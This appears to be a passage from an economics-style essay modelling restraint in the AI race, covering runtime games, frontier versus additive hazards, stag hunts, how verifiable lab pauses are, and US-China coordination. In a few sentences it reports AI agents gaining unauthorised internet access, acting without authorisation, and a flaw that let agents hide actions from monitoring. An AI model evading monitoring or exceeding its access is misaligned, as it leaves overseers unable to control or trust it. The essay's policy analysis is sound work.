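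The events of 2026 look at first like rivals following one another. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in August to a yellow flag in motor racing, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement to slow down. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. By late November Anthropic had also delayed its next training run.

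Shared news can make runtimes fall together even if no developer responds to any other. With no spillovers in the runtime game, a bloc runs for 40 years whatever its rival does. If an incident convinces both blocs that the hazard is 1.25 percent a year instead of 1 percent, each cuts its runtime to 20 years. If half the benefit spills over, each cuts from 26.7 years to 13.3, even though a bloc in that version lengthens its runtime when only its rival cuts back. In both cases, an observer who saw only the two runtimes would wrongly conclude that the blocs were following each other.

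Several shared causes were present in 2026. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after a July incident involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face, and other laboratories could learn from the same incident. Siegler also points to a White House plan to vet frontier models before release, which would give every laboratory a reason to prepare. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) offers a commercial explanation, which is that spending billions on the biggest models may not be the best way to sell AI.

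Rivals' releases do little to separate these explanations. OpenAI's pause began around 20 September, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Anthropic must have built that model well before the pause, so the release cannot have been a response to it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a lead of several months. This episode is more informative, since rivals evidently did not slow down as much as Anthropic did, but it doesn't reveal the direction of their response. A lead shrinks whether rivals speed up, keep their pace or slow down slightly.

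Anthropic's later delay would be a better test, because Amodei said no safety incident had caused it. If rivals changed their training plans after learning of it, shared alarm would be less likely to explain the change. No public record yet shows whether they did.

A call for common rules is also weaker evidence of restraint than an actual slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", since large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs and start-ups can't. Suppose three firms in the water market each have fixed costs of 400, which leaves each with a profit of about 106. A rule that costs every firm another 110 makes all three unprofitable, but if one leaves, the other two earn 390 each. A developer could therefore want regulation even if it saw no danger. That motive wouldn't make the rule harmful,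 because in most of the models fewer developers also means less danger.

### Whose use creates the danger

In the running example the blocs' hazards add, so a year of use by either bloc is equally dangerous. A frontier hazard changes the game even if every other number stays the same. With no spillovers, suppose that only the longer of the two runtimes creates danger. Bloc i's payoff is then

(6 + 0.1Tᵢ) · e^(−0.01 max(T₁, T₂)).

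Bloc i can extend its runtime to match its rival's, Tⱼ, and gain growth without adding any danger. Beyond that point, it faces the same choice as Jones's single planner, who stops at 40 years. Its best response is therefore the larger of 40 years and Tⱼ.

Any runtime of 40 years or more is an equilibrium if both blocs choose it. If both run for 80 years, for example, neither gains by cutting back alone, because it would lose growth without making anyone safer. The best equilibrium is 40 years each, which is also the best choice for the two blocs together. It gives a 67 percent chance of survival and a payoff of 6.7. At 80 years each, the payoff falls to 6.3, and beyond about 95 years both blocs would be better off without AI.

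Real hazards may lie between these extremes. In the next table, the longer runtime counts in full, and the first column gives the share of the shorter runtime that also counts.

| Share of the shorter runtime that adds danger | Equilibria (years each) | Survival at 40 years each | Payoff at 40 years each | Joint optimum (years each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (frontier hazard) | 40 or more | 67% | 6.7 | 40 |
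| 0.25 | 40 to 340 | 61% | 6.1 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 to 140 | 55% | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 1 (hazards add) | 40 | 45% | 4.5 | 0 |

Forty years each is an equilibrium in every row, but the blocs' problem differs between rows. With a frontier hazard, they need only avoid the longer equilibria, and talking to each other might be enough. When the hazards add, forty years each is the only equilibrium and is far too long, so talk alone cannot help. In the rows between, the blocs face both problems.

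The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a similar distinction in 1983 for public goods that people provide voluntarily, such as flood defences. In his "sum" case, everyone's contributions add up, as when countries cut carbon emissions. In his "weakest-link" case, the smallest contribution determines the result. For example, if each islander builds the dyke on their own stretch of coast, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Restraint under a frontier hazard is a weakest-link case, because the danger to both blocs depends on the one that holds back least.

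In Hirshleifer's remaining case, "best shot", the outcome depends only on the largest contribution. An example would be a safety technique that one laboratory discovers and publishes. Suppose that two blocs each run for 40 years under hazards that add, and that a discovery would halve the hazard but take 1 from the discoverer's payoff. The discoverer's payoff would still rise from 4.5 to 5.7, and its rival's would rise from 4.5 to 6.7. Each bloc would therefore make the discovery if the other would not, but would prefer that the other make it.

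Emery and colleagues find that teams rely on one another's precautions. Their finding applies if AI safety works like cutting carbon emissions, which they contrast with building a dyke.

Under a frontier hazard, a newcomer adds danger only if it pushes the frontier further or prompts others to do so. In Gan's model, the laboratories' hazards add, so the result depends on whether a newcomer raises the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If it doesn't, going from two laboratories to three raises research from 11 to 50 percent of computing and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 percent. With four or five laboratories, research takes 95 percent of computing and the chance of catastrophe reaches 81 percent. If each newcomer adds a hazard of its own, laboratories may do less research as their number grows, but total risk still rises with each addition, up to five laboratories.

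The evidence from 2026 does not settle which rule fits AI. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and incidents of that kind probably add up across developers. Safety advocates also warn about smaller models that anyone can download and alter, which would be dangerous even if another developer had the most capable model. Altman and Brockman warn instead that something vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control, a danger that comes from the most capable system, wherever it is. A frontier hazard seems the better starting assumption for losing control of a superintelligence, while a sum across developers seems better for misuse and ordinary accidents.

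### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. According to an argument that circulated in 2026, this description is wrong once the risk of catastrophe is high enough, because building AI alone is then worse than nobody building it.

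Some illustrative payoffs show the reasoning. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1, catastrophe −9 and a world without the AI 0. Suppose that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe, with probability p, and that two builders are equally likely to win. A side that builds alone expects (1 − p) − 9p, which is negative when p is above 10 percent. At 20 percent, one side's payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
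|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −2.6 |
| Build | −1.0 | −1.8 |

Each side does best to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Each side should pause if it thinks the other is at least 44 percent likely to pause. At a risk of 5 percent, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

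The result also depends on the assumption that the loser's AI is harmless. If each side's AI had an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the payoff when both build would fall from −1.8 to −3.2. Pausing would then be better even if the rival builds.

The runtime game also depends on how the blocs' hazards combine. Suppose each bloc must either abstain or run for 40 years, with no spillovers. If the hazards add, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the hazard is between about 0.64 and 1.28 percent a year, and above that range each bloc abstains whatever its rival does. Under a frontier hazard, the game is never a prisoner's dilemma. Below about 1.28 percent, both blocs prefer running together to abstaining together, and above it they are in a stag hunt.

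The dispute matters for policy because the two games need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement must penalise a side that breaks it, whereas in a stag hunt each side only needs to be confident that the other will comply, so the main task is verification.

### Whether anyone can see or reverse a pause

Under a frontier hazard, the value of restraint depends on whether the rival notices it and follows. Suppose two blocs plan to run for 80 years. If one cuts back to 60 without the other noticing, its payoff falls from 6.3 to 5.4. If the other sees the cut and follows, both get 6.6.

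OpenAI's September pause was hard to follow from outside. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement of the restart to 23 October. A rival that relied on public statements would have thought the pause lasted 33 days instead of 11.

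Anthropic's delay is even harder to check. As Tech Trenches points out, the company is the only source for both the original November date and the new one. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. This is better evidence than a blog post, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk. Outsiders could not have inferred the delay from Anthropic's product releases, since it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after the filing.

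Learning about rivals' progress late may do little harm by itself. In the earlier example based on Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, if rivals learned of a model like Mythos only after four months, the hazard needed to sustain restraint would rise from 1.5 to about 1.54 percent a year. But firms in the pacing model eventually see each other's true progress. A rival that could never check whether Anthropic had delayed a training run would have a more serious problem.

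Even a developer may not know everything its own systems do. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. According to The Straits Times, they found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

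The White House accord deals more with internal oversight than with what rivals can see. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Gan describes its four layers: internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. But they don't have to publish audit results, so a laboratory learns little from the accord about its rivals' pace. The accord also sets no penalties, and no new law had followed by the end of November, according to a report carried by Ya Libnan.

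Amodei proposes embedding independent evaluators inside companies. An evaluator with an employee's access could confirm to rivals that a training run had stopped, without revealing how the model works.

These pauses are also easy to reverse. OpenAI's lasted 11 days, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to resume. Laboratories' research plans are therefore closer to a game in which players can change speed at any time than to Cournot's single choice of quantity. Computing capacity takes longer to change, so the Cournot model fits deployment better.

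### How blocs differ from laboratories

When laboratories compete for the same customers, one laboratory's expansion lowers the market price, which gives the others a reason to build less. A government deciding how much AI to use for defence or research faces no such fall in price when its rival uses more, so this reason to expect a downward-sloping response largely disappears for blocs.

Blocs may also value their power relative to each other, which makes spillovers negative. In the runtime game, if each year that one bloc runs its AI makes its rival lose 80 percent as much as the first bloc gains, each bloc runs its AI for 200 years and the chance of survival is 2 percent. If the rival loses as much as the first bloc gains, the game has no equilibrium, because each bloc always wants to run its AI for 40 years longer than the other.

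How much relative position matters depends partly on whether early leads last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two economies that differ in their AI technology, how widely they deploy it and how much hardware they have. Technology spreads from the leader to the follower, which narrows the gap. But the leader also improves its AI by learning from deployment and spends the profits on more hardware, which can widen the gap. Simulations under many assumptions produced both outcomes, and a lead could become permanent even if AI did not speed up its own development.

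The long-term effect of a pause depends on whether leads shrink or grow. If a pause puts a bloc six months behind and the gap shrinks by 20 percent a year, the bloc is less than a month behind after ten years. If the gap grows by 20 percent a year, it is about three years behind. In the first case, the bloc can wait to see whether its rival also pauses. In the second, it has to catch up early, and Sytsma finds that a follower's efforts are most effective while the gap is still small. Where leads compound, a bloc is therefore more likely to see its rival's restraint as an opportunity. Sytsma's model leaves out loss of control and other failures of the AI itself, so it can explain why a bloc would hurry but not how far fear of a catastrophe would offset that reason.

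Blocs also know less about each other's progress. Emery and colleagues, whose model applies to states as well as companies, give the example of the atomic bomb. The American government continued developing it despite the fear of igniting the atmosphere, partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. Better information can ease such a race, unless it shows that the rivals are close. But it doesn't slow a programme that has other reasons to continue. The draft notes a report that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became clear that Germany would lose the war.

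The United States and China have begun to exchange some information. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' September announcements of a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

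An incident channel could reduce danger even if neither bloc responds to the other's restraint. Suppose one bloc learns from an accident that the hazard is 1.25 percent a year instead of 1 percent. With no spillovers, it cuts its runtime from 40 years to 20. The chance of survival is 47 percent if its rival doesn't learn this and still runs for 40 years, but 61 percent if the rival learns it and also cuts back to 20. The first bloc therefore has a selfish reason to share the news.

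But it would have the same reason to exaggerate, because it gains whenever its rival runs for less time. A rival that understands this may ignore a bare warning. Shared testing methods would help, since the rival could check the warning by repeating the test on its own systems.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to limit speed or runtime. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit the same day that the United States opposed any global regulation to "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness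 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports continuing friction over American restrictions on advanced chips.

A Cournot model is plausible for laboratories' deployment choices, but their research needs a model with a prize and adjustable speeds. For blocs, a contest or stopping game seems the better starting point for both deployment and research, unless the blocs share much more of the benefit than they do now.

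### Measuring the response

To learn whether restraint leads rivals to expand or follow, researchers need an event that changes one developer's plans without changing what others believe about the danger. A fire at a data centre, a late delivery of chips or a delayed connection to the power grid could serve. In the runtime game with half the benefit spilling over, a delay that forced one bloc to run for 10 fewer years would make the other run for 5 more. With the same reaction function, a shared alarm would make both cut back by the same amount.

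Researchers would need weekly figures for each developer's computing, divided into training, other internal use and service to customers. If a laboratory's service fails, its customers may move to a rival at once, which would raise the rival's use even if the rival had not decided to expand. Training and internal research would therefore be a cleaner measure of the rival's decisions. Researchers would also need to know how many spare chips the rival had, because a developer at full capacity cannot expand.

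A rival cannot respond to a delay it doesn't know about, so if it seems not to respond in the first few weeks, it may simply not have heard. For Anthropic's delay, the period to watch would start with the October prospectus, not Amodei's essay five weeks later. Dated internal risk forecasts from each company would help to distinguish a response to Anthropic from a change in beliefs about danger.

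The same method would be much harder to apply to blocs. Export controls reduce one bloc's computing power, but they also signal hostility, which may make the target race harder. With only two main blocs and few such events, researchers might never have enough cases to separate the two effects. Laboratories are more promising, and an embedded evaluator could collect the most useful record: the date each company planned to start a training run, the date it actually started, and what it knew about its rivals on both days.
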